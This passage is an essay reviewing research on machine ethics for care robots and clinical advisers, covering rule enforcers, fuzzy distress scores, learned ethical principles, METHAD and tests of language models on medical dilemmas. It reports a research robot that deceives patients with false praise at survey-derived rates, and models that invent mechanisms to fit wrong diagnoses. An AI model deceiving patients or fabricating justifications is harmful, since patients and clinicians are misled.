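In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built software that applies the rules while a robot is working. Their imagined robot helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and diet. It has a camera and a tablet screen, and receives heart rate, activity and glucose readings from the patient's watch.

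Nine rules cover the robot's work. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she has to wait. If her glucose is low, it instead gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. If someone asks for a patient's data, the robot shares it only if the patient has consented and the person asking has the authority to see it.

The enforcer is a separate program that runs alongside the robot's ordinary software. It works in a loop:

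1. A monitor collects sensor readings and turns them into the conditions that appear in the rules. At 26°C or above, for example, the room counts as too warm.
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs through the rules to see whether any of them now applies.
3. If one does, the enforcer sends the required action to the robot, where it takes precedence over whatever the robot had planned.
4. If none applies, the enforcer leaves the robot alone.

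The last step depends on a stated assumption: the researchers treat the robot's behaviour as ethically acceptable whenever no rule applies, provided that the rules are complete. The enforcer therefore does nothing in a situation that the rule writers forgot to cover.

To test the software, they generated 750 situations by giving random values to the conditions, and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The enforcer chose the right action every time. Its instruction reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and never more than 104 milliseconds after. The enforcer's own processing took 43.6 milliseconds of the average, including only 1.68 to evaluate the rules. With much larger, artificial sets of rules, doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the evaluation time, but sets of around 300 clauses still took less than a third of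 a second. A patient would not notice the delay, so speed is not a reason to avoid this kind of check.

The tests provide much less evidence about care. The robot's sensors were simulated, so the enforcer always received correct information about the patient. The researchers demonstrated only one of the nine rules on ARI, a real humanoid robot, and that prototype did not yet handle time limits.

The rule they demonstrated shows how much can depend on the word "unless". It applies when a patient in a training session is not exercising:

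- Normally, the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise.
- Unless she did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages her.
- Unless it has already encouraged her, in which case it asks what she would like to do.
- Unless the exercises have caused her physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In the published logic, the program considers each exception only if the one before it applies, so the robot does not always stop when the patient is hurt, although most people would take the last line to mean that it does. If she finishes all her repetitions but hurts her knee on the final one, the program never reaches the last exception, and a minute later the robot shows her the next exercise. If she stops early because of the knee, the robot first encourages her to go on.

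De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot would not call a nurse for a patient who merely lacked motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems. This division is reasonable if whoever writes the ordinary software knows about it. But the mealtime rule follows the same pattern. Its last exception alerts a nurse when the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and under the published logic it applies only if she is also asleep and dreaming. If she is awake and not ready to eat, the robot only reminds her to eat.

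The 750 tests could not have revealed this, because the researchers used the same reading of "unless" to work out the expected answers. In the York language, by contrast, the outermost exception that applies seems to decide the outcome, in which case the same sentences would stop the session for the injured knee. A nurse who approves a rule in plain English therefore needs to see what the robot will do in each combination of circumstances, as in the table for the curtains.

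### Measuring "highly distressed"

A logic program can combine "undressed" and "highly distressed" without error, but the robot must first determine whether each is true of the user. Townsend and colleagues assume that their dressing robot can detect distress from the user's speech and facial expression, and that a smart watch can provide other readings. They also propose a rule requiring the robot to tell the user when it is using emotion recognition.

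In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) use fuzzy logic to turn sensor readings into a decision about the curtains. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. This suits words like "distressed" and "old", which have no sharp boundary.

Deciding whether the user is dressed is the simpler half of the problem. In one example, the user gives each kind of clothing a value, such as 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.8 for a nightgown and 1 for a dress, and sets a threshold of 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so she counts as dressed. In another example, one sock and a hat add up to 0.23, so that user does not count as dressed. This part of the method is attractive because the user chooses the numbers herself.

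The program estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It first converts each reading into degrees of membership in categories such as "young" or "middle-aged". By the paper's formulas, a 40-year-old is young to degree 0.10, middle-aged to degree 0.29 and not old at all. For someone of that age, a heart rate between 90 and 153 counts as medium, one above 180 as high, and one between 153 and 180 as partly each.

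A table of rules then assigns low, medium or high distress to combinations of these categories. Four readings with three categories each give 81 combinations, and someone has to decide the distress level for each. Each rule's weight is the smallest of its four degrees, so a rule counts only as much as its worst-fitting part. The program then takes a weighted average of the distress levels, counting low as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. If the result is above 0.6, the program classifies the user as highly distressed and the robot opens the curtains.

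Assadi and Inverardi give a final score of 0.635 for their example, just enough to open the curtains, but leave out the arithmetic. An invented case shows how it works. Take a 40-year-old whose blood pressure and temperature are both fully medium, and suppose that the table then rates her distress as medium if her heart rate is medium and high if it is high. Her heart rate is 156. This is 3 beats into a band 27 beats wide, so it is high to degree 0.11 and medium to degree 0.89. Four rules apply:

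| Age category | Heart rate category | Smallest degree (weight) | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (0.10) | Medium (0.89) | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Young (0.10) | High (0.11) | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Middle-aged (0.29) | Medium (0.89) | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Middle-aged (0.29) | High (0.11) | 0.11 | 0.8 |

The two medium rules have a combined weight of 0.39, and the two high rules have a combined weight of 0.21. The weighted average is (0.39 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.8) / 0.60, or about 0.61, so the robot opens the curtains. At 155 beats a minute, the score would be 0.58 and the curtains would stay closed. Fuzzy logic makes the reasoning gradual, but the curtains must be either open or closed, so the final decision still needs a sharp cutoff.

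Where to set that boundary is a moral choice, because it determines how upset a woman must be before her wish outweighs her privacy. Assadi and Inverardi set it at 0.6 because that is where the curve for high distress rises above the curve for medium distress on their graph. A boundary of 0.65 would have reversed the outcome in their own example. The shape of the curves does not show whether she would rather be seen or be refused. The user could presumably set this boundary too, as she does for clothing, but the paper does not propose it.

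The heart rates are a more basic problem because they match a common guideline for exercise rather than a scale of distress. Under that guideline, a 40-year-old's maximum heart rate is about 180 (220 minus 40), and a good workout lies between 50 and 85 per cent of that, or 90 to 153. A sobbing woman might have a heart rate of 110. If her other readings were medium, she would score 0.5, and the robot would explain to her why the curtains have to stay closed. Her score might be even lower if she took a beta blocker, a common heart drug that slows the pulse. A patient with a fever and a racing heart could count as highly distressed while feeling calm.

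Assadi and Inverardi report no test on patients, so it is unknown how often their score would agree with a nurse's judgement. Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms if high distress is uncommon. Suppose one in 20 refusals of tablets comes from a highly distressed patient, and the detector catches nine in ten of these cases but wrongly flags one in ten of the others. Out of 1,000 refusals, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two in three alarms would be false. A ward could tolerate this if each alarm only brought a nurse to the bedside, but such alarms would be a poor basis for letting the robot overrule anyone.

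Such a detector may work least well for the patients who most need it. ALS can weaken the muscles of the face and voice, so a program that relies on grimaces or a strained tone may miss severe suffering. The Alter-Ego robot in Milan avoids part of this problem by asking patients to mark their own pain on a scale. That method is better for anyone who can answer, and a dressing robot could likewise ask a user how upset she is.

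### Disagreement among the rule writers

The York group wants many people to help write the rules, including users, carers, health workers, lawyers, engineers and community leaders. Townsend and colleagues don't expect them all to agree, and admit that discussion may uncover deeper disagreements than anyone had suspected. They argue that an open process at least makes the rules legitimate, and that people may have to accept some conflicts. Calinescu and colleagues are stricter. They say the developers may have to cancel the robot if the people involved can't agree on a set of rules, and they consider this a good outcome.

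In practice, the group that writes the rules can be much smaller. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four academics to review their nine rules. All four had published on SLEEC rules and worked in fields related to computer science. Two thought that not sharing a patient's data without her consent protected her autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, and the researchers sided with the third.

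That dispute affected only a label, but the choice of reviewers can also affect patients. One of the four suggested a rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of being tired while exercising, but do nothing if they prefer to exercise in silence. A diabetes nurse would probably have pointed out that tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar and asked that the robot check the glucose reading first.

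In their 2025 paper, Townsend and colleagues suggest using a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls to keep rule writers from favouring people like themselves. The writers imagine that they don't know what place in society they will have, so any of them might turn out to be the patient. The paper cites experiments in which people who reasoned this way gave more weight to those who were worst off. The exercise may well make a healthy engineer more careful, but he can't learn from it what it is like to depend on a machine to get dressed, which someone who does could quickly tell him.

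Agreement is also less necessary if the rules can differ between patients. De Sanctis and colleagues keep the rules separate from the rest of the robot's software, so that staff can replace them while the robot is running, and they suggest adapting them to individual users. Staff could then remove the first curtain defeater for a woman who doesn't care who sees her, and the second for a woman who minds very much. Somebody would have to ask each woman while she was dressed and calm, and ask again from time to time in case she changed her mind.

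## Principles learned from ethicists' decisions

It is hard to write down in advance how upset someone must be before her wishes outweigh her privacy, but often easier to say what should happen to one patient. The Andersons, who built the medication robot described earlier, therefore ask ethicists to decide particular cases, and a program works out a principle that fits all their answers.

In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) first tried to learn principles from ethicists' decisions, with a program that advises health workers. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), the later programs EthEl, for reminders in elder care, and GenEth, for dilemmas in any field, also learn by inductive logic programming. This technique looks for a logical rule that accepts all the examples marked true and none of those marked false.

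### The refusal in numbers

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson rate each action by how far it satisfies or violates a list of duties. For medication reminders, the duties are to minimise harm, maximise benefit and maximise respect for autonomy. Each duty gets a score, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. Scores range from −1 to 1 for harm and autonomy, and from −2 to 2 for benefit.

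Suppose the patient refuses a vitamin tablet. The robot can notify staff or accept her refusal. With invented but plausible scores, the comparison looks like this:

| Action | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify staff | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The program looks only at the differences. The principle it learned from the ethicists' cases prefers notifying if at least one of these clauses holds:

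- *Harm clause:* the harm difference is at least 1.
- *Benefit clause:* the benefit difference is at least 3.
- *Mixed clause:* the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1.

The robot should tell someone if doing so prevents harm or secures a large benefit. Otherwise, it may tell someone only if doing so barely interferes with the patient's choice and has no serious drawback.

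In the vitamin case, the robot accepts the refusal because the case meets none of the clauses. Its harm difference is 0, below the harm clause's minimum of 1. Its value for the benefit clause is 1, below the minimum of 3, and its value for the mixed clause is −2, below the minimum of −1. If the tablet is an epilepsy drug, accepting the refusal could lead to a seizure, so the harm score for accepting drops to −1. This raises the harm difference from 0 to 1, so the harm clause applies and the robot notifies staff.

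Suppose the patient has epilepsy, but a clerk has merged her file with that of a woman who takes vitamins. The robot calculates 0, 1 and −2, accepts her refusal and tells nobody. With the right history, it would have calculated 1, 1 and −2 and alerted a nurse. The merged file caused the error, so the ethicists' principle is no less sound, and collecting more of their opinions would not have helped.

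The method at least makes such a mistake visible. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can show how two options compared on each duty and which part of the principle decided between them. A nurse who has reason to check can see at once that something is wrong if skipping an epilepsy drug scored 0 for harm.

### How the program finds the clauses

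In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), the program starts with a principle so general that it prefers any action to any other. It then raises the minimum differences until the principle no longer endorses a choice that the ethicists rejected. If this also excludes a choice that they approved, the program adds another clause to let that choice back in.

Two invented cases, scored only for harm and autonomy, illustrate this. In the first, a patient refuses vitamins and the ethicists say the robot should accept the refusal. Accepting scores the same as notifying on harm and 2 points higher on autonomy, so the differences are 0 and 2. The program has to approve these differences and reject the reverse, 0 and −2, which it can do by requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1.

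Next, a patient refuses an epilepsy drug, and the ethicists say that the robot should notify. Suppose notifying clearly prevents harm (1) and accepting the refusal clearly allows it (−1), so the differences for notifying are 2 on harm and −2 on autonomy. The current principle wrongly rejects notifying, because −2 is too low on autonomy, and approves accepting the refusal, which has differences of −2 on harm and 2 on autonomy. To fix this, the program adds a requirement to the existing clause that the harm difference be at least −1. It also adds a new clause that approves any action with a harm difference of at least 1. The result is the published medication principle without its benefit scores.

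The example also shows a weakness, because both cases involved differences of 0 or 2 and the program had not learned how to handle a harm difference of 1. In the epilepsy calculation above, the differences of 1, 1 and −2 satisfied the harm clause, so notifying ranked higher. But if the robot tests whether accepting is better than notifying, the signs reverse, and −1, −1 and 2 satisfy the mixed clause, so the principle ranks each action above the other. A robot that only tests whether to notify will fetch the nurse, but one that compares the actions both ways may treat them as equally good and choose either. The contradiction disappears with a harm difference of 2, and further cases decided by ethicists should remove it at 1 as well.

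GenEth catches contradictions between cases. Suppose two patients refuse the same epilepsy drug and their cases have identical scores, but the ethicists want the robot to report only one of them, because the other has her doctor's permission to stop. The program flags this as a contradiction, because cases with identical scores cannot have opposite answers. The ethicists must then name the missing feature or use a wider range of scores. This is an advantage over asking a committee for its general views, because people often leave out the fact that decided the matter for them.

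### Where the scores come from

The robot needs information that the principle does not supply, such as that a missed dose scores −1 for harm. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons say that much of this information comes from the patient's doctor. They give the example of a man who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. His doctor may have told the robot to contact her if he starts to drink heavily, because this could be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with his medicines. The robot should then call her instead of pouring the wine.

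This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves less to the learned principle. Whoever scores a missed dose as −1 instead of 0 has in effect decided that the robot will report it. Someone must set these scores for each drug and each patient, and update them when the treatment changes.

The scores also change with time. Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot called ETHEL that reminds a resident to take a medicine meant to keep him comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. Waiting would do little harm at this point, so ETHEL accepts. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the drug. When he ignores the reminder, ETHEL explains the problem, and when he still doesn't agree, it fetches a nurse. A good nurse would do much the same for the patient who wants to be left alone until ten o'clock.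 Because the scores change, the robot needs no separate rule for postponements.

ETHEL is fictional, but the Andersons have put a principle of this kind into a NAO robot, which they believe was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, describes a later version with six possible actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, engaging with her, warning her, notifying staff and looking for something to do. The robot scores each action on seven duties and picks the best. In the paper's worked example, the robot chooses to remind the patient because only that action honours its commitments, even though charging would do more to keep it ready for work. Warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy, and notifying staff scores −2.

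The robot works from ten perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". None records why a resident refused or which drug it was, so the robot needs that information from staff or the resident's record. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report running the method on both a simulated and a real robot. This shows that a machine can make the calculation while it works, but not that residents are better off.

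### An Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson checked the principles with a version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a machine passes if its choices match those of an ethicist often enough. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent.

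The figure slightly overstates how well the program did. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions also came from the training cases, for which the program had already been given the right answer. Still, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17 of the 28.

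The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The Andersons argue that a machine is unlikely to be given that task, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect fewer such disagreements about how machines should behave, because people are more likely to agree on how a machine should treat them than on how they should treat one another.

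That may be true of reminders. People don't have to be polite to a robot, and few would want one to argue with them for long. But when a patient refuses a tablet, the robot has to decide whether to try again, which is very like the question that divided the ethicists. The Andersons' limit therefore has the same problem as Kochetkova's consensus cases, because the robot would first have to recognise the harder refusals.

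### METHAD

MedEthEx dealt with a single kind of dilemma. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program designed at the Technical University of Munich to cover many more. METHAD advises whether to go ahead with a medical treatment. It has no body or sensors. A member of staff, ideally together with the patient, answers 20 questions, and the program returns a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour).

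The first questions are about the patient's health and what would happen without treatment. The next are about how much the treatment might lengthen or improve her life, how likely that is, what harm it might do and how much risk she accepts. The last are about her wishes, and include whether she is an adult, how capable she is of deciding, how well any advance directive (written instructions for a time when she cannot decide) fits the situation, and how well a relative who speaks for her knows what she would want.

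METHAD processes the answers in a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of named concepts joined by weighted influences. The map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case and others for principles such as beneficence. At each step, every node multiplies the value of each node that influences it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

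new value of node *i* = *f*(Σ *w*ⱼᵢ × value of node *j*)

Here *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from node *j* to node *i*, and *f* is an S-shaped function. A common choice is *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns a total of 0 into 0.5. The program repeats the step until the values settle, then reads the recommendation from an output node.

In a simplified example with invented weights, a capable adult refuses a treatment that would help her a great deal. The inputs for capacity and adulthood are both 1. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.5, the autonomy node receives 1.3 and takes the value 0.79. Suppose the beneficence node has a value of 0.8 and raises the output with a weight of 0.9. Because she refuses, autonomy lowers the output. If autonomy has a weight of −0.6, the total is 0.72 − 0.47 = 0.25, the output is 0.56, and METHAD would recommend treating her against her will. If the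 weight is −1, the total is −0.07, the output is 0.48, and METHAD would recommend not treating her.

METHAD's recommendations therefore depend on the weights, which it learns with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights and keeps those that produce recommendations closest to the ethicists' answers. It combines these sets to produce a new generation, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

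### Sixty-nine cases

Meier and colleagues needed cases with answers to train METHAD. They rejected court rulings because the law and ethics can differ, and surveys of the public because a survey cannot convey the detail of a real case. A post on BMJ's blog, however, supports a method that begins by asking people for their moral views. Meier's Munich team instead used 69 cases of the kind that hospitals refer to clinical ethics committees, taken from published collections. Where a collection gave no answer, the team's own ethicists entered the decision they thought a committee would most likely reach. METHAD therefore learned to predict what committees recommend, which may not always be right.

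The researchers trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested its recommendations against the ethicists' answers on the rest. They split the cases in three different ways and trained ten models on each split. An output of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to treat.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
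| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The most important figure, 75 per cent, is uncertain. Even if the 69 cases were a fair sample of hospital dilemmas, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 64 and 84 per cent. The figures for individual types are even less certain. The mental health result is based on three cases, so it shows little except that more cases are needed.

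A drop from 92 to 75 per cent is unsurprising, because each model had to set 54 weights from about 46 cases, and a model with that many weights can fit the peculiarities of its examples. The researchers also added variants of the original cases, each with one value changed. If a split put one version of a case in the training set and another in the test set, the test was easier than it looks.

Agreement also doesn't measure how far a recommendation was from the ethicists' answer. Meier and colleagues point out that an output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists' answer was 0.6, while 0.55 counts as right if their answer was 1. They also report the average distance, which was 0.11 in training and 0.23 on unseen cases. They call the results promising for such a small database and say that METHAD would need hundreds more cases. That seems fair, since a system that disagrees with ethicists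 one time in four is still a poor guide for a nurse who has no ethicist to ask.

### Treating people who said no

METHAD's early mistakes were worse than the averages suggest. When a fully competent patient refused a treatment that would help greatly, the program consistently scored treatment 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. This is one of the more settled questions in medical ethics, since most ethicists hold that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die.

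In many of the program's training cases, doctors expected a treatment to add years of good life with few side effects, and the correct answer was to treat. These patients usually wanted the treatment too, so the program had little chance to learn that a patient's wishes could outweigh everything else. Meier and colleagues added variants in which the patient's autonomy decides the outcome. In one of their later examples, the recommendation to treat rises sharply as the medical benefit spreads through the map, then falls below 0.5 once the patient's capacity takes effect.

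The correction appears to have worked, since refusals have the best score of any type. But it worked because the researchers already knew the answer and noticed the program's mistake, which they might have missed on a less familiar question. It also seems odd to teach a program by example something that could be a simple rule. Meier and colleagues give such a rule themselves, under which doctors follow the wishes of any adult patient who is fully able to consent. They object that rules allow only true or false, and that a full set would become long and convoluted. That is a good reason to have the program learn the unclear cases, but not to make a competent patient's right to refuse depend on 54 adjustable weights.

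METHAD would also be too limited for the case of the woman who refuses her tablets. It can advise on whether to give her the drug, but it cannot recommend coming back at ten, asking what is wrong or fetching a nurse.

### Why justice is missing

METHAD uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, leaving out justice because people disagree about which distribution of care is fair. Some put free choice first, while others prioritize equal access, the good of the community, or the greatest total benefit. Health systems differ accordingly. The British NHS weighs the cost of a treatment against the years of good life it brings, while American health care has traditionally left people to arrange their own protection. Meier and colleagues did not want to build one country's politics into the program, so METHAD considers only the individual patient, and its users must decide whether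 a treatment costs too much.

They add that the distribution of resources matters little in most discussions of individual cases. This is easier to accept for a committee that meets about one patient than for a robot that serves a whole ward. Without a principle of justice, a program would ignore the fact that time the robot spends arguing with one patient is time taken from the others.

### The commentaries and the reply

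The article attracted a great deal of criticism. On their project page, Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *METHAD*, list 26 published commentaries.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that METHAD is biased towards treatment, partly because its output has no neutral midpoint. An output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval, and a node with the common S-shaped function produces 0.5 when the arguments on both sides cancel out, so the program would recommend treatment in a perfectly balanced case. Meier and colleagues had already said that outputs near the middle mark borderline cases that need a closer look, but their test still sorted every output into yes or no. It would be easy to add a band, say from 0.4 to 0.6, in which the program refers the case to people.

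Coin and Dubljević also think that METHAD gives too much weight to outcomes. It has separate questions about a treatment's possible benefits and harms, but none about fairness. The number of questions does not determine the balance by itself, because training could give the patient's wishes more weight than both. But METHAD's trouble with refusals by competent patients is what one would expect if Coin and Dubljević were right.

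Their remaining objection is that many of the inputs are matters of opinion. METHAD offers four levels of capacity, from "not capable" to "fully capable". Two nurses could reasonably disagree about whether a feverish patient is marginally or moderately capable, and METHAD might then give them different advice. Someone who saw only a precise-looking result of 0.58 would not know that it depended on a nurse's difficult judgement.

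Coin and Dubljević prefer their own model, which scores the person acting, the deed and the consequences, and allows a zero for anything unknown. They would start with only the situations where all three are good or all three are bad. This is cautious, but it excludes nearly everything a hospital would want advice about. A robot that overrides a patient's refusal in order to prevent a seizure does a questionable deed with a good result, so a person would have to decide the case.

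Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare what counts as a good decision in diagnostic imaging and in clinical ethics. In imaging, a good decision finds cancer if and only if the patient has it, but for clinical ethics they set accuracy as only one of two goals. Accuracy is also harder to check in clinical ethics, which is a problem for both METHAD and GenEth. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but no test can show whether a program or an ethicist is wrong when they disagree about a refusal.

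In their reply to the commentaries, whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, Meier and colleagues separate criticism of how they built METHAD from the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. They had raised that question themselves, and wrote that they intend no unsupervised use in the foreseeable future. They suggest that METHAD could help train medical students, or give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee. Teaching is the safer use, because a student can argue with bad advice in a seminar and no patient suffers, while a family may treat the same advice as a final decision.

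### Adding up four principles

The Dutch researcher Matthijs Pontier, co-editor of *Machine Medical Ethics*, built a reasoner that uses a simpler calculation. *Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, treats the four principles as goals, with autonomy the most important, then non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. For each action, the program multiplies the importance of each goal by its estimate of how far the action serves that goal, then adds the four results. It selects the action with the highest total. The six clinical simulations mentioned earlier used this method.

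Anderson and Anderson refer to a formal proof in their earlier work that simple weights of this kind cannot capture how duties interact. In a plain sum, enough small advantages can always outweigh a serious objection.

Pontier and colleagues avoid part of this problem by the way they calculate autonomy, which they divide into two kinds. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference, and combines privacy with physical and mental integrity. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice, and the program calculates it by multiplying scores for information, cognitive functioning and reflection. It then multiplies positive by negative autonomy, so if the patient entirely lacks either one, her autonomy score is zero.

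Multiplying the scores gives ordinary people a low overall score, though. A patient who scores 0.8 each for information, cognition, reflection and freedom from interference gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. Few people reflect deeply before refusing a tablet while watching television, so the program may underrate many valid refusals.

The division also allows the program to restrict a patient's freedom now for the sake of her autonomy later, as when she enters a rehabilitation clinic. Pontier and colleagues report that the program's decisions agreed with those of Dutch judges in medical cases, some involving compulsory treatment. Judges hear evidence before they order such treatment. A robot that reasoned the same way about whether a patient should take tonight's tablets could justify putting a lot of pressure on her for the sake of her future independence.

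### A choice of ethical theories

All these programs combine several duties into one answer, but a group at Georgia Tech and Penn State keeps the ethical theories separate. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes a task in which a NAO robot helps an older person practise sorting pills. When the person makes a mistake, the robot can say so or offer false encouragement to keep them from giving up.

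In early 2020, the researchers surveyed 100 members of the public and received usable answers from 22 of the 30 ethics experts they invited. They used the answers to build separate sets of cases for ordinary moral opinion and for five theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Someone chooses a theory in advance. The robot then checks whether the person it is working with is doing acceptably or poorly, and whether they are calm or frustrated. It finds the matching case and selects an action.

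It makes that selection at random, using probabilities taken from the survey. If 60 per cent of the answers favoured deception in a given situation, the robot would deceive about six times in ten. A patient who made the same mistake twice could be praised the first time and corrected the second. The Andersons would keep a machine out of matters on which experts disagree, but this robot acts on them, and its treatment of the patient varies with the disagreement.

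The robot's two yes-or-no observations also leave out facts that matter in this example. Praise for a wrong answer may be harmless in a game with sweets, but it could be dangerous if the person will sort real heart tablets at home next week. Chen and colleagues present the system as a research tool and say they still plan to test it with people.

### No sign of clinical use

No hospital appears to use any of these programs to make or guide decisions about patients. The Andersons' robot is a prototype, and so is the Munich program, according to IEAI's *METHAD* page. Newer work has often returned to the same dilemma, but only in the laboratory. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a simulated resident postpones a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that he has not taken the medicine. It then has to decide what to do, given that he apparently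 only pretended to agree.

Hospitals do have a reason to want help. Meier, in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, notes that clinical ethics committees now deal with such dilemmas, and that their work takes a lot of labour and sometimes involves long waits. A committee that answers next week is no use to a nurse with a refused tablet tonight. (Meier also compares METHAD with ChatGPT, and concludes that an ideal adviser would combine features of both.)

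A hospital could test METHAD without risk by running it on new cases alongside its committee and keeping the output sealed until the members had decided. This would show how often the two agree on cases that don't come from a textbook. If two members of staff each answered the program's 20 questions about the same patient, the test would also show how often their answers differ.

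## Language models given clinical dilemmas

A nurse using METHAD has to describe the patient by answering 20 questions. With a language model, she can describe the case in her own words, including the television programme and the patient's wish to be left alone until ten o'clock. The model can also suggest options that METHAD lacks, such as coming back later, and it explains its advice in fluent English.

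A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answer, by predicting which words are likely to come next. As Meier points out, those reasons don't necessarily reflect why the model gave that answer. A nurse who asks a chatbot why it sided with the doctor will get a plausible case for the doctor, but that case may have played no part in the answer. METHAD doesn't produce arguments, but an ethicist can inspect how much weight it gives to autonomy.

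### The woman who refused a caesarean

In 2023, Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT a short case. A woman who is 36 weeks pregnant arrives at hospital in labour. The obstetrician decides she needs a caesarean because a complication could put her and the baby at risk, but she refuses and insists on a vaginal delivery. ChatGPT replied with a paragraph on each of the four principles and did not recommend either course.

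Meier thought the model handled beneficence and justice well but made grave mistakes about the other two principles. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her refusal would be ethically the same whether the refusal endangered only her own health or the baby's life too. In Meier's view, the case is a dilemma only because these situations differ. A capable adult may refuse treatment that would save her own life, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, but the duty to prevent harm may outweigh her refusal if it endangers someone who cannot yet decide. METHAD's worst early mistakes involved the same kind of refusal.

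Not everyone accepts that the baby's interests can outweigh the woman's refusal. English law, for example, lets a woman with mental capacity refuse a caesarean even if the baby may die. But Meier's criticism holds either way, because an adviser has to notice that a second life is at stake before it can judge how much that matters.

This test is now old, and Meier warns that the failings of one model do not show that its successors share them. He also complains that chatbots often list arguments without taking a stance, partly because their makers restrict what they may say, but this already looks dated. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (January 2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues put 50 dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each, and told them to recommend one of two options. The models declined in only nine of 6,000 answers. Without the instruction to choose, ten of the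 models still picked an option about 99 per cent of the time. The prompt still listed two options, which invites a choice, but these models do give definite advice.

### Familiar cases with one detail changed

The case of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion probably appears many times in a language model's training text. If a model recommends respecting the refusal, it may be repeating the textbook answer without taking the particular patient into account. Researchers can test for this by changing a detail that matters, for instance by making the patient a Witness who has agreed to the transfusion, so that there is no refusal to respect or override.

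In 2025, Soffer and colleagues altered well-known ethics puzzles in this way and found models answering the original versions. Mount Sinai, whose researchers led the work, announced that even the most advanced models "can make surprisingly simple mistakes". Newer models have since replaced those tested, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with the same puzzles, so it is unclear how much the newer models have improved on them.

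*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes a stricter version of the method, using 30 pairs of riddles in which the original and altered versions differ by only a few words. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and still leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that three days have passed. Someone who still brings up the horse is answering from memory. Wording and length can't explain a difference in the results because they are nearly the same in both versions.

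*MedEinst* (2026) tested models on diagnosis, a closer parallel to work on the ward. It changed the deciding evidence in diagnostic cases and sorted the errors of three models, including GPT-5. Sometimes a model never mentioned the new evidence, and sometimes it mentioned the evidence but settled on the usual diagnosis without testing it. The more advanced models also invented mechanisms to make the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

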